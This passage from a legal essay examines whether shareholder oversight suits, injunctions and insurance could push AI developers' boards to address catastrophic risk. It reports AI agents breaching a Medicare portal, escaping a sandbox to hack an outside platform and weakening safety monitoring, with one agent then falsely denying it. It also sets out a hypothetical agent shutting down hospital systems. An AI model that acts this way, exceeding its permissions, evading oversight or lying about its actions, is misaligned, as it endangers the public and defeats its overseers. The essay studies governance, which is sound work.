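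Alphabet paid an average of about $148 a share, and its shares ended 2025 at roughly twice that price, so the purchases look like a bargain so far. To prove a loss, the plaintiff would have to show that the share price would have been lower if investors had known how Google trained its models. Even then, the loss would be the amount Alphabet overpaid, not the whole $169.6 billion.

The loss is more certain in the privacy suit because Alphabet has already paid much of the money. *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that an Oklahoma police pension fund cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general, a $350 million settlement with stockholders and over €600 million in French penalties. But it is hardly an AI case, since most of the alleged violations involve older products,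 such as location tracking and private browsing.

Such a suit might end like an earlier one in the same court, in which stockholders sued Alphabet's leaders over antitrust violations. In May 2025, the stockholders filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025). Alphabet, the company the suit was meant to benefit, bore most of the cost because it agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance.

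The suits against Adobe, Apple and Alphabet over training data are very similar. The same lawyer, David Wissbroecker, signed all three complaints, and the same investor, Phil Rosen, is the plaintiff against Apple and Alphabet. All three complaints cite a "tidal wave of litigation" against AI companies as a warning to the board. They also wrongly attribute Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to a case brought by music publishers. Anthropic agreed to pay the money to authors, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) reports.

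The five suits fit the pattern only in part. All the companies are rich, and all the complaints rely heavily on public documents, but most of the plaintiffs sued when someone else had already sued the company and it had not yet paid much. The D&O Diary calls these follow-on suits and gives another example from Uber, where a stockholder blamed the board for practices that led passengers to sue over sexual assaults. In its view, injury, privacy and discrimination claims over AI could lead to suits against directors in the same way.

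Such a suit is much easier to file than to win. Copyright is positive law, so these plaintiffs avoid the problem that defeated SolarWinds's stockholders. But judges disagree about whether training on copyrighted works is illegal. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, one judge found Meta's training lawful, and the authors who lost want to appeal, citing conflicting rulings elsewhere. As long as judges disagree, directors can plausibly say they believed the training was legal, though downloading books from pirate sites is harder to defend.

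These cases may also end without any ruling on AI oversight. The complaints against Adobe, Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet over copyright are in federal court because they include a federal claim that directors misled stockholders before a vote. A judge who dismisses that claim can decline to decide the state-law claims about the directors' duties.

### Incidents closer to catastrophic risk

Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the cases dated from May or June. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely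 unacceptable".

On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases. According to ABC News, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents involve the kind of behavior that makes people worry about losing control of AI, and OpenAI documented them. But none appears to have cost the company a significant sum, and OpenAI was still private, so few of its stockholders had any reason to sue. For an oversight claim, the months of silence may matter more than the Medicare breach itself. If OpenAI's directors knew that Australian law required the company to report the breach sooner and let the delay continue, a plaintiff would have a legal violation and evidence of bad faith, though she would still need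 a loss larger than her lawyers' fees.

A false police tip made by an Anthropic model in 2026 is an even weaker basis for a suit. Someone the police wrongly suspected might have a claim against Anthropic, but the damages would be tiny for a company of that size. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot sue over failures before then, including the unauthorized access to outside systems that the company disclosed in October.

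These incidents will probably matter most in later lawsuits. If an OpenAI agent does serious damage in 2027, a plaintiff could start with the cases the company published and ask what the board did after each one.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lawsuits by the families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots could also lead to a derivative suit. In one federal case, a man's estate alleges that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and then himself (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). His mother's estate has sued OpenAI separately in California state court.

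In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case go ahead without waiting for the state case because he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the dispute. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, so a trial or settlement could still be a long way off.

Suppose OpenAI loses several of these cases and pays $500 million. It would have a clear loss, and the families' lawyers might have obtained internal messages that a stockholder could never get by inspecting the board's records. A stockholder could argue that directors had ignored reports of suicidal users. The stockholder might also allege a violation of California's SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, though OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

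OpenAI would still have few stockholders willing to sue, while Alphabet has many more. Its subsidiary Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by several families over chatbots made by Character.AI, a startup whose technology Google had licensed. But Alphabet is so profitable that those settlements would have to be very large to count as a serious corporate loss.

Deaths linked to chatbots are closer to catastrophic risk than copyright disputes are, because they involve a model doing something dangerous that its developer did not want. They are still a limited guide, since a board that learned to protect vulnerable users would have no particular reason to learn how to stop an agent from attacking a power grid.

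### An agent in thirty hospitals

In one hypothetical case, a listed Delaware company sells an AI agent that maintains customers' computer systems. The company is large enough to face the strictest duties under SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk. In its safety framework, it promises that if the agent shuts down any customer's systems without permission, it will withdraw the agent from hospitals and power companies until engineers have fixed the cause.

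In March, the agent shuts down a warehouse company's servers. In June, it does the same to a chain of dental clinics. Nobody is hurt. The safety chief reports both incidents to the board in writing. In her June report, she identifies the same fault in each and points out that the framework requires withdrawing the agent. Managers reply that this would cost $300 million in sales. The minutes record that the directors will "revisit the matter in the autumn".

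In September the agent disables systems at thirty hospitals for two days, and eleven patients die. The company pays $900 million to families and hospitals and $100 million in legal costs and penalties. It also loses $1 billion in profit as customers leave. It was worth $200 billion before the incident and easily survives.

The plaintiff has strong evidence of notice because the directors received two written reports about the same fault in the same product, which were much more specific than a general warning that agents can be unpredictable. The directors' response is worse for them than silence would have been, because they compared the cost of obeying the framework with lost sales and postponed the decision. They also knew that their company had been violating SB 53 since June.

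The loss is about $2 billion. Causation is also unusually simple, because the agent could not have disabled the hospitals' systems if the company had withdrawn it in June.

Any stockholder who owned shares in June and kept them could bring the claim. Delaware's limits on inspecting records would not hurt her much, because she could still get minutes and board presentations. If most of the current directors attended the June meeting, she could argue that they could not fairly decide whether to sue themselves. A judge would probably let the case proceed. The directors might still win at trial, for instance by showing that the company's lawyers had honestly advised them that the dental-clinic incident did not trigger the promise.

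A Delaware ruling from January 2026 makes that prediction more plausible. The Court of Chancery let the oversight claim over sexual misconduct at eXp World Holdings proceed against the company's directors and chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls such misconduct a rare basis for oversight suits. Like the eXp case, the hospital case would rest on a failure to respond to clear warnings, but it would also involve a broken safety promise, eleven deaths and a $2 billion loss.

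### Changing one fact at a time

If the safety chief had kept both reports to herself, the directors would not have ignored any warnings. The plaintiff would have to show that the board had made no good-faith effort to hear about such incidents, which would be difficult if a committee met regularly to discuss safety. The safety chief could face a claim instead.

Prompt action would also protect the board. Suppose the directors withdrew the agent in June, engineers repaired it, and outside testers approved it before it returned to hospitals in August. If an undetected fault then caused the September disaster, the deaths and the loss would be the same, but the directors would have made an honest attempt to fix the problem, as Boeing's board did before the door-plug blowout.

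The claim would probably also fail if the framework had never promised a withdrawal. The directors would have left a dangerous product on sale for the same reason, but a Delaware court could treat that as a business risk unless the company had broken some other law. The plaintiff would do best with evidence that salespeople had lied to hospitals about the earlier shutdowns, and that the directors either knew or had no system for finding out.

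The warnings also have to be about something similar to the disaster. If the March and June reports had been about an agent that sent customers the wrong invoices, they would prove that the company made faulty agents, but not that the directors knew the agent in this case might shut down a hospital.

Now suppose the families sue only the hospitals, whose contracts limit their claims against the developer to the fees they have paid. Few customers leave, and the developer loses $5 million in all. The directors' conduct is just as bad, and the oversight claim against them might survive a motion to dismiss, but a law firm working for a share of the recovery would have little reason to spend years on it.

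If the company were private, the same $2 billion loss might produce no suit at all, for want of a willing stockholder.

An oversight suit works best after a disaster large enough for the recovery to cover the legal fees but small enough for the company to survive. Suppose the agent disables most of the country's hospitals, thousands of people die, and the company owes $400 billion. The evidence against the directors would be as strong as after a smaller disaster, but the company would be bankrupt and the directors could pay only a tiny part of the loss.

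### Do small cases prepare boards for large ones?

Suits over small incidents could make large incidents less likely when both have the same cause. An agent that exceeds its permissions at a dental clinic might also do so at a power station. A board that feared a suit over the clinic incident might demand prompt reports, limit what agents can do and learn how to withdraw a product quickly. These measures would also help in a much worse emergency. Small incidents also let directors measure things such as how long the company took to notice that an agent had gone wrong.

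Boards would instead learn from the 2026 suits to oversee compliance with copyright and privacy law. In the November complaint, the plaintiff asks the court to order "effective oversight of compliance with copyright and BIPA laws" at Alphabet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). BIPA is an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. A board could fully obey that order, with lawyers checking every book and recording in the training data, without ever asking whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon.

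Directors who consider only the company's money could give too little attention to catastrophic risk. Take a hypothetical developer worth $300 billion that faces a 20 percent chance each year of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, an expected cost of $300 million a year. It also faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $30 trillion of harm and wipes out the company. The expected harm to the world is $3 billion a year, but the expected cost to the company is only $30 million, because it cannot lose more than its own value. Its board would treat copyright as ten times more important than catastrophe, even though the expected harm to the world from catastrophe is ten times the expected cost of the settlement.

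Directors can address both risks. Alphabet, for example, can afford copyright lawyers and biosecurity experts. But a board's time is limited, and boards tend to set their agendas around lawsuits they have already faced. A committee that spends most of a meeting on pending claims may have little time left for a danger that has never led to a lawsuit.

The effect will therefore depend on which small incidents cost companies money. Expensive claims over agents that exceeded their permissions or weakened their own monitoring would push boards to address some of the failures that could lead to a loss of control. So far, companies have paid far more over copyright than over those incidents. Some of the worst dangers may never produce a small incident that boards could learn from. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, for example, the first incident could be the catastrophe.

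## Can a court intervene before any harm occurs?

A court could in principle intervene before any harm occurs by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Damages awarded after a civilization-scale event would come too late to help anyone. A stockholder seeking an injunction would also avoid some obstacles to a damages claim, because she would have to show a threat to the company but not a past loss, and the directors' wealth would not matter.

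Delaware judges issue injunctions against directors, mostly over mergers. In the takeover fight for Revlon, they stopped the board from completing a deal that favored one bidder. In February 2011, Vice Chancellor Laster delayed a vote on the sale of Del Monte, a food company, by 20 days because a bank advising its board had a conflict of interest. Those orders concerned particular deals, with documents a judge could read and a deadline. Delaware courts do not appear to have issued an injunction in an oversight case requiring a board to monitor a risk or end a dangerous practice.

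### What a stockholder would have to show

Courts do not rule on a dispute until it is ripe. In a 2014 insurance case, the Delaware Supreme Court treated a dispute as ripe when litigation seems unavoidable sooner or later and the important facts have stopped changing. A complaint that a board might mishandle next year's model would not meet that standard. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if the board currently had no way of receiving test results, because the neglect would already have begun even if nobody had been hurt. But the facts at a frontier developer change quickly. The board could set up a committee while the case was pending and argue that nothing remained to decide.

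Lawsuits over oversight usually take years, and developers release new models every few months. The stockholder would therefore probably need a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. She would have to show that she was reasonably likely to win, that the company faced irreparable harm without the order, and that the order would do more good than harm.

A stockholder who sues before any harm occurs would normally need evidence of bad faith to show that she is likely to win. She might try to rely on gross negligence instead, since an exculpation clause in the company's charter protects directors only from paying damages, and she would not be asking for any. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, because *Stone* treats oversight failures as disloyalty. Relying on gross negligence would also make it harder for her to sue without the board's consent. Stockholders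 usually do that by showing that most directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, but directors protected by an exculpation clause do not face that risk for gross negligence. She would need some other reason to doubt their impartiality, such as close ties to the chief executive.

Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it. The destruction of the company would easily qualify, but judges refuse injunctions against speculative harm, and a tail risk is by definition unlikely. If an AI agent shut down a dental clinic last month and the company is about to install it in hospitals, the harm is specific and imminent. An estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity at some unknown date is of a far greater danger, but a judge would probably find it too vague to act on.

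The balance of hardships depends on whose losses count. Suppose a one-month delay would cost a developer worth $300 billion about $3 billion. If only the company's losses count, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of ruin by more than 1 percentage point. If the judge also counted $30 trillion of harm to outsiders, that threshold would fall to about 0.01 percentage points. Judges do consider an injunction's effects on other people, but the suit belongs to the company, so the stockholder could not rely on the judge to use the lower threshold.

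The Court of Chancery's rules also require anyone who obtains a preliminary injunction to post security, in an amount set by the judge, in case the order turns out to be wrong. An investor with a few shares could not cover even a small part of $3 billion.

### Massey Energy's two lawsuits

Massey Energy's stockholders sued its directors over safety before the 2010 mine explosion. They later brought claims over the explosion too, but lost them after the company was sold. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) described what led to the earlier suits. In a 2005 memo, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". He wrote days later that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In 2006 a fire at one of Massey's mines killed two miners, and the company later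 pleaded guilty to willfully violating safety standards.

The first suit, in 2007, accused the directors of failing to make Massey obey safety and environmental laws. It ended in a 2008 settlement that required a new board committee to report on safety every quarter. A worried investor in an AI company might want something similar, but the settlement did not prevent the explosion almost two years later. Federal safety citations kept rising, and in 2009 inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders against Massey, its highest total ever. The directors attributed the increase to stricter enforcement across the industry and left Blankenship in charge.

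An investigation commissioned by West Virginia's governor blamed the explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine on the failure of three basic protections: ventilation to clear methane, crushed limestone to keep coal dust from igniting, and water sprays to put out small fires. In 2009, inspectors had issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from danger there, nearly 19 times the national rate.

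Strine thought the claims in the second suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. He was less sure they would succeed at trial. He saw some tension in the idea that Blankenship had planned to profit by knowingly taking risks that could destroy the mine. A frontier developer's directors could make the same point about a catastrophe that would ruin their own company.

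The stockholders asked Strine to block Massey's $8.5 billion merger with Alpha Natural Resources because Massey's board had not put the claims in a trust to keep them out of the deal. *In a Must-Read Opinion, Delaware Court Rejects Bid to Block Massey Merger* (2011) reports that courts in West Virginia and Delaware refused to block it. Strine ruled on May 31, 2011, the day before the stockholders' vote, and gave three main reasons.

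The claims were probably worth much less than the stockholders thought. Their expert put the harm to Massey at $900 million to $1.4 billion, but Strine pointed out that this was the cost of the disaster, not the amount anyone could recover from the directors. The stockholders would have to prove that the directors knew they were breaching their duty, and the directors' insurance came to only $95 million.

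Strine also found no irreparable harm, because the stockholders could still seek money after the merger. They could sue the directors over the price, ask a court to appraise their shares, or press Alpha to bring the claims. He admitted that all of these routes were difficult.

Finally, he thought an injunction would do more harm than good. Stockholders could reject the merger themselves, and Alpha was offering 27 percent more than Massey's share price on the day of the explosion. Alpha also had a good safety record, and delaying the merger would have left the mines under managers whom the plaintiffs considered unsound.

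The second reason for denying the injunction, that the stockholders could seek money later, looks worse in hindsight because they eventually lost the right to do so. According to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the case then stood still for five years. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) recounts that Chancellor Bouchard dismissed the derivative claims in 2017, along with the claims that the plaintiffs had brought on stockholders' own behalf, which he ruled belonged to the company.

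The 2011 ruling does not settle whether a court would order a company to make its products safer, because the stockholders in that case were trying to protect a claim for money. An investor trying to stop a dangerous release could argue that no later payment would repair the damage, but she would still have to prove that the danger was imminent.

### To stop, to monitor or to halt

A court would be most willing to order a company to stop breaking the law. Suppose a stockholder sues because a developer is selling a model without the tests that its safety framework promised, in violation of California's SB 53. A judge could forbid further sales until the company has run the tests. The judge would not need to decide how dangerous the model is, because the framework specifies the tests and directors have no authority to let the company break the law. The directors might object that only California's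 attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The stockholder could reply that she is suing to enforce their duty to the company, not to enforce the statute. In practice, the board would probably have the tests done before a judge ruled.

Ordering the board to create a reporting system would be harder, although this order fits an oversight claim best. It would be a mandatory injunction, which requires action instead of forbidding it. In 2014 a Delaware judge ordered the board of C&J Energy, an oilfield-services company, to look for other buyers for 30 days before its stockholders voted on a deal with a rival, Nabors. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order, a step that *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Revlon Standard and Reverses Chancery's Injunction* (2014) describes as rare. In its opinion, on the Delaware Courts website, the court objected that the order took away Nabors's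 contractual rights without any finding that Nabors had helped the board do wrong. Midpage's *C & J Energy Services, Inc. v. City of Miami General Employees'* (2014) summarizes an earlier ruling that orders requiring action need a trial or undisputed facts. A stockholder might therefore have to wait years for an order requiring the board to create a system for hearing from its safety staff.

The judge would also have to decide what the system should include. In *Caremark*, Allen left the design to the board's business judgment. A vague order, such as one for "regular reports on dangerous capabilities", might produce only one slide every quarter, while a detailed order would require the judge to design an AI company's safety program. As Massey's committee shows, a required structure can achieve little if managers do not change. Boards have usually accepted such reforms in settlements, as Boeing's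 did after the 737 MAX crashes.

An English case shows how a court may react when a shareholder asks it to order a better strategy. The environmental group ClientEarth held 27 shares in Shell, the oil company, when it sued Shell's directors in February 2023. According to CMS's *ClientEarth's derivative claim against directors for alleged breaches of duties*, ClientEarth wanted the court to order them to adopt and carry out a strategy to manage climate risk. It also accused them of failing to comply with a Dutch court's order that Shell cut emissions by 45 percent by 2030. In *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023), Mr Justice Trower of the High Court of Justice refused to let the claim proceed. He considered it the directors' job to balance climate risk against other concerns, and he found the proposed order too imprecise to enforce. The ruling does not bind Delaware courts, but a judge there could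 have the same objections to an order that an AI developer "manage catastrophic risk".

A court would be least willing to halt development altogether. If training the next model is lawful, the decision to train it is a business judgment, and stopping it could ruin the company on whose behalf the stockholder is suing. The judge would have to decide when development could resume, probably while the company's scientists disagreed about whether it was safe. A halt could also deprive customers and suppliers of what their contracts promised, as the C&J order did to Nabors. Rivals outside the case would continue developing their models. The stockholder's chances would improve if the company's framework required a pause once a model passed a particular test. She could then ask the court to enforce that promise under SB 53, and such an order would be much closer to one telling the company to stop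 breaking the law.

### Records, demands and votes

Besides seeking an injunction, a stockholder has several options before harm occurs, the most useful of which is probably to inspect the company's records. Delaware lets her do this to investigate possible wrongdoing if she has a credible basis for suspicion, which is far less than proof. In 2020, in a dispute over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a stockholder need not show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order it to comply.

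Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to company records may hinder prevention less than they hinder lawsuits, because a shareholder can still get the board minutes and presentations that show what directors have been told. If three years of minutes never mention tests for dangerous capabilities, she could raise the gap with the board while there is still time to close it. But the company can require her to keep the records confidential, so she may be unable to warn other investors. She also has to suspect wrongdoing, not just danger, so METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in its own policy would be a better basis for inspection than a general fear of superintelligence.

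A shareholder can also demand that the board act, for instance by running the missing tests or suing an officer who skipped them. The business judgment rule protects a board that considers such a demand in good faith and refuses it. Another drawback is that Delaware courts treat the demand as conceding that the board can judge that matter impartially. In 2019 the Court of Chancery treated a letter about directors' pay as a formal demand, although the letter stated that it was not one. But a specific written warning would be valuable evidence if the board ignored it and the company later suffered a disaster.

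Strine said that stockholders' primary protection against incompetent management is electing new directors. He noted that Massey's poor safety record had been public for years and that the plaintiffs had stayed invested anyway. They had also benefited from the higher profits that come from spending less on safety. Investors in an AI developer may similarly prefer an early release, since outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Even investors who wanted more caution could not outvote the founders at Alphabet or Meta.

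### The California suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco for an order much closer to a halt. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The nonprofits argue that the companies do not understand their systems well enough to control them and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

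The suit relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models whose risks are catastrophic
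- releasing models that hack other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best one it had on the filing date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

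The case is against companies and does not concern directors' duties, so the nonprofits do not have to own stock, prove what any director knew or show that a company lost money. They can rely directly on harm to the public, but they must also show that they lost money or property themselves. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports their allegation that advances in AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

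The injunction will be harder to win than the right to sue. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds substantial evidence of safety problems but a considerably weaker case for this injunction. He objects that the complaint tends to treat a system that isn't fully understood as one that can't be controlled, although people safely use many things they cannot fully predict, such as medicines. A limit on "more capable" models would also be hard to enforce, since a new model might be better at programming and worse at biology. The judge may prefer to leave the question to lawmakers. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) notes that Democrats who had just won control of Congress were stressing the need to regulate AI.

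Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant by November 13, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

State attorneys general have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the motion may not have prompted the pause. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

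Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A board that wants to pause may therefore face less legal risk if it acts alone than if it coordinates with rivals.

A victory for the nonprofits or the states could also strengthen later oversight claims. If a judge ruled a practice unlawful and a board knowingly let it continue, stockholders could point to a violation of law, which the stockholders in SolarWinds could not.

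## Who pays when directors settle or lose?

When stockholders recover money in an oversight suit, the directors' insurers usually pay it. Delaware law bars a company from paying a settlement or damages in a derivative suit, so a director sued this way over an AI disaster would have only the company's insurers and her own savings to cover them. Insurers cap what they will pay, and few directors could add much.

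### What the company can pay

Companies usually promise to cover their directors' costs in lawsuits about their work, a promise called an indemnity. Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) lets a company cover more when outsiders sue a director than when stockholders sue her on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. If a customer sues a director who acted in good faith, the company may pay her legal fees and any settlement or damages. In a derivative suit, it may pay only her legal fees. If the court finds her liable to the company, the company cannot pay even those fees unless the court decides she fairly deserves the money.

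Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors* (2022) explains that the limit exists because a company that reimbursed its directors would be paying the damages to itself. If directors paid the company $100 million and it reimbursed them in full, the company would recover nothing from the suit.

Legal fees alone can be very large. In the privacy suit against Meta's leaders, the plaintiffs obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses before trial, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Under the settlement, the defendants kept their right to claim their legal costs from Meta. The plaintiffs' lawyers took their fees out of the money Meta was due to receive, so Meta could bear much of the legal cost on both sides.

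### What insurance adds

Directors' liability insurance usually has three parts:

- Side A pays directors directly when the company cannot indemnify them, either because the law forbids it or because the company has no money.
- Side B repays the company when it does indemnify them.
- Side C covers the company itself, mainly against investors' securities suits.

Side A, which has no deductible, pays for the settlement of an oversight suit. According to Business Law Today's *D&O Game Changer*, even very large, rich companies buy it because of this gap in what they may indemnify. The policy's three parts often share one limit, and legal fees count toward it, so a long case can leave less money for a settlement. Some companies buy extra Side A cover that only their directors and officers can use.

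Delaware lets a company insure its directors against liabilities that it could not lawfully indemnify. Stockholders thus fund the premiums that protect directors from claims brought on the company's behalf. Insurance is less circular than indemnification because the insurer collects premiums from many companies, so a company that suffers a disaster receives money it did not already have.

Since 2022 Delaware has let a company insure its directors through a captive, an insurer that the company owns and funds itself. This arrangement is much closer to an indemnity. According to the official summary of the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 203* (2021), a captive can pay judgments and settlements in derivative suits, including some liability for failed oversight. An independent administrator, or people with no stake in the claim, must approve payments to current directors. If a settlement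 requires notice to stockholders, the company must also tell them if its captive will help pay for it.

Suppose a frontier developer puts $5 billion into a captive insurer, probably far more cover than it could buy elsewhere. If the captive pays the developer $1 billion to settle an oversight suit, the directors are safe, but the company has only received its own money back. A judge can consider this when deciding whether to approve the settlement, although the statute does not require any particular finding.

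### Why both sides want to avoid a verdict

Directors' policies usually exclude deliberate crime, deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit. Delaware requires captive insurers to exclude these too, along with knowing violations of law. But the captive exclusion applies only after a final, unappealable court decision in the underlying case has established the misconduct. The insurer cannot prove it in a separate coverage lawsuit. Ordinary insurers often accept similar terms. A settlement contains no court finding of misconduct, so insurers can pay to settle even very serious allegations.

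Bad faith does not always trigger the exclusion. Directors could be liable for a reporting-system failure and still have cover from a captive insurer if they knew they had no way of hearing about safety tests but did not know that managers were skipping legally required ones. Directors who knew the company was breaking California's SB 53 and let it continue would be much more likely to lose their cover. In the hypothetical case of the AI agent in thirty hospitals, the directors had read a report of the violation and postponed dealing with it.

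The company in that case lost $2 billion. Suppose the directors have $250 million of insurance left and could raise $90 million themselves. If a final judgment finds that they knowingly let the company break the law, they lose their insurance coverage and the company can collect at most $90 million. A $150 million settlement paid by the insurers would be better for the company than winning at trial, and it would cost the directors nothing.

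The insurers have more reason to resist settling, since a finding of deliberate lawbreaking could free them from paying. But the court might find the directors liable on narrower grounds and leave the insurers owing the full $250 million. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the policy limit can owe more than that limit.

Directors can sometimes keep their insurance coverage even after losing at trial. In 2015 a Delaware judge found that David Murdock, chief executive of the fruit company Dole, had committed fraud when he bought out its other stockholders. Murdock settled before the judgment became final. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the insurance policy's fraud exclusion did not apply and that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud.

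### The largest oversight settlements

| Company | Settlement | Who paid | Directors' own payment | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes (2021) | $237.5 million | Insurers | None | About 1% of the crashes' cost to Boeing |
| Meta, privacy (2025) | $190 million | Insurers | None | About 2% of the $8 billion once sought |
| Walmart, opioids (2024) | $123 million | Insurers | None | About 4% of its $3.1 billion opioid settlement |
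| Blue Bell, related partnership suit (2020) | $60 million | Unclear | Unclear | The oversight claim itself did not settle |

The settlement documents strongly indicate that insurers paid in the Boeing and Walmart cases. Boeing told its stockholders that the defendants would have their insurers make the payment, and The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes the same term from the agreement. Walmart's agreement defined the settlement as money paid by the insurers, according to The D&O Diary's *Walmart Opioid-Related Duty of Oversight Derivative Suit Settled for $123 Million* (2024), and BLB&G, a law firm for the plaintiffs, confirms that the insurers paid. The D&O Diary also lists opioid-related oversight settlements of $175 million at McKesson and $124 million at Cardinal Health, both drug distributors.

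Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders only had to "cause the Insurers" to pay their settlement, but headlines can suggest that directors pay with their own money. Tom Hals of Reuters reported that the defendants had "agreed to pay the company $190 million". The agreement also ended a claim that Zuckerberg had sold stock on inside information, which he denied. No court had ruled on that claim, so the insurers could pay the whole settlement without anyone deciding whether he had made an illegal profit.

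After four failed mediations, the parties in the Meta case agreed to settle on the second morning of an eight-day trial. Besides the money, Meta promised quarterly reports on privacy problems to a board committee and removed Zuckerberg's power to decide on directors' conflicts of interest, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025). A judge approved the deal in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports.

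Blue Bell's $60 million settlement, which included $9 million for lawyers, ended a suit about the liability of a controlling limited partner (Montgomery's *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod* (2020)). Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled in December 2025 that the settlement had no effect on Jack Marchand's oversight claim, which Marchand's estate has continued since his death (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025)).

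Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) links the trial to the company's "skimpy insurance". Insurers have paid to settle such claims at many other companies, but Blue Bell's leaders had no directors' liability insurance to fund a settlement. If they lose, they may have to pay damages themselves.

### Thirteen cases in 25 years

The best-known study of personal payments by directors is *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner. They found thirteen cases from 1980 to 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies (those who do not also work for the company as managers) had paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets.

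Two of the thirteen involved Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed after accounting frauds. Enron's outside directors paid $13 million of their own money and WorldCom's paid almost $25 million, in both cases to settle investors' securities claims rather than oversight suits. The study concluded that outside directors with good insurance risk their own money only when several things go wrong together, notably when the company is insolvent and the likely damages exceed the insurance. Those conditions were rare in 2006, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could easily produce them.

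The study is now twenty years old, and Delaware courts have since become more willing to let oversight claims proceed. Aneiros and Woody argue in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* that this change has increased directors' risk and will put more pressure on their insurance. But the largest recent settlements suggest that insurers have so far absorbed the extra cost. The Boeing, Walmart and Meta cases all survived motions to dismiss, yet the directors contributed nothing to the settlements. Settlements this large are a biased sample, because they come from companies that could afford good insurance.

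Directors do return large sums when a suit concerns money they received. In 2023, Tesla's directors agreed to return cash and stock options worth about $735 million to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves. Oversight claims rarely involve anything so easy to identify and return.

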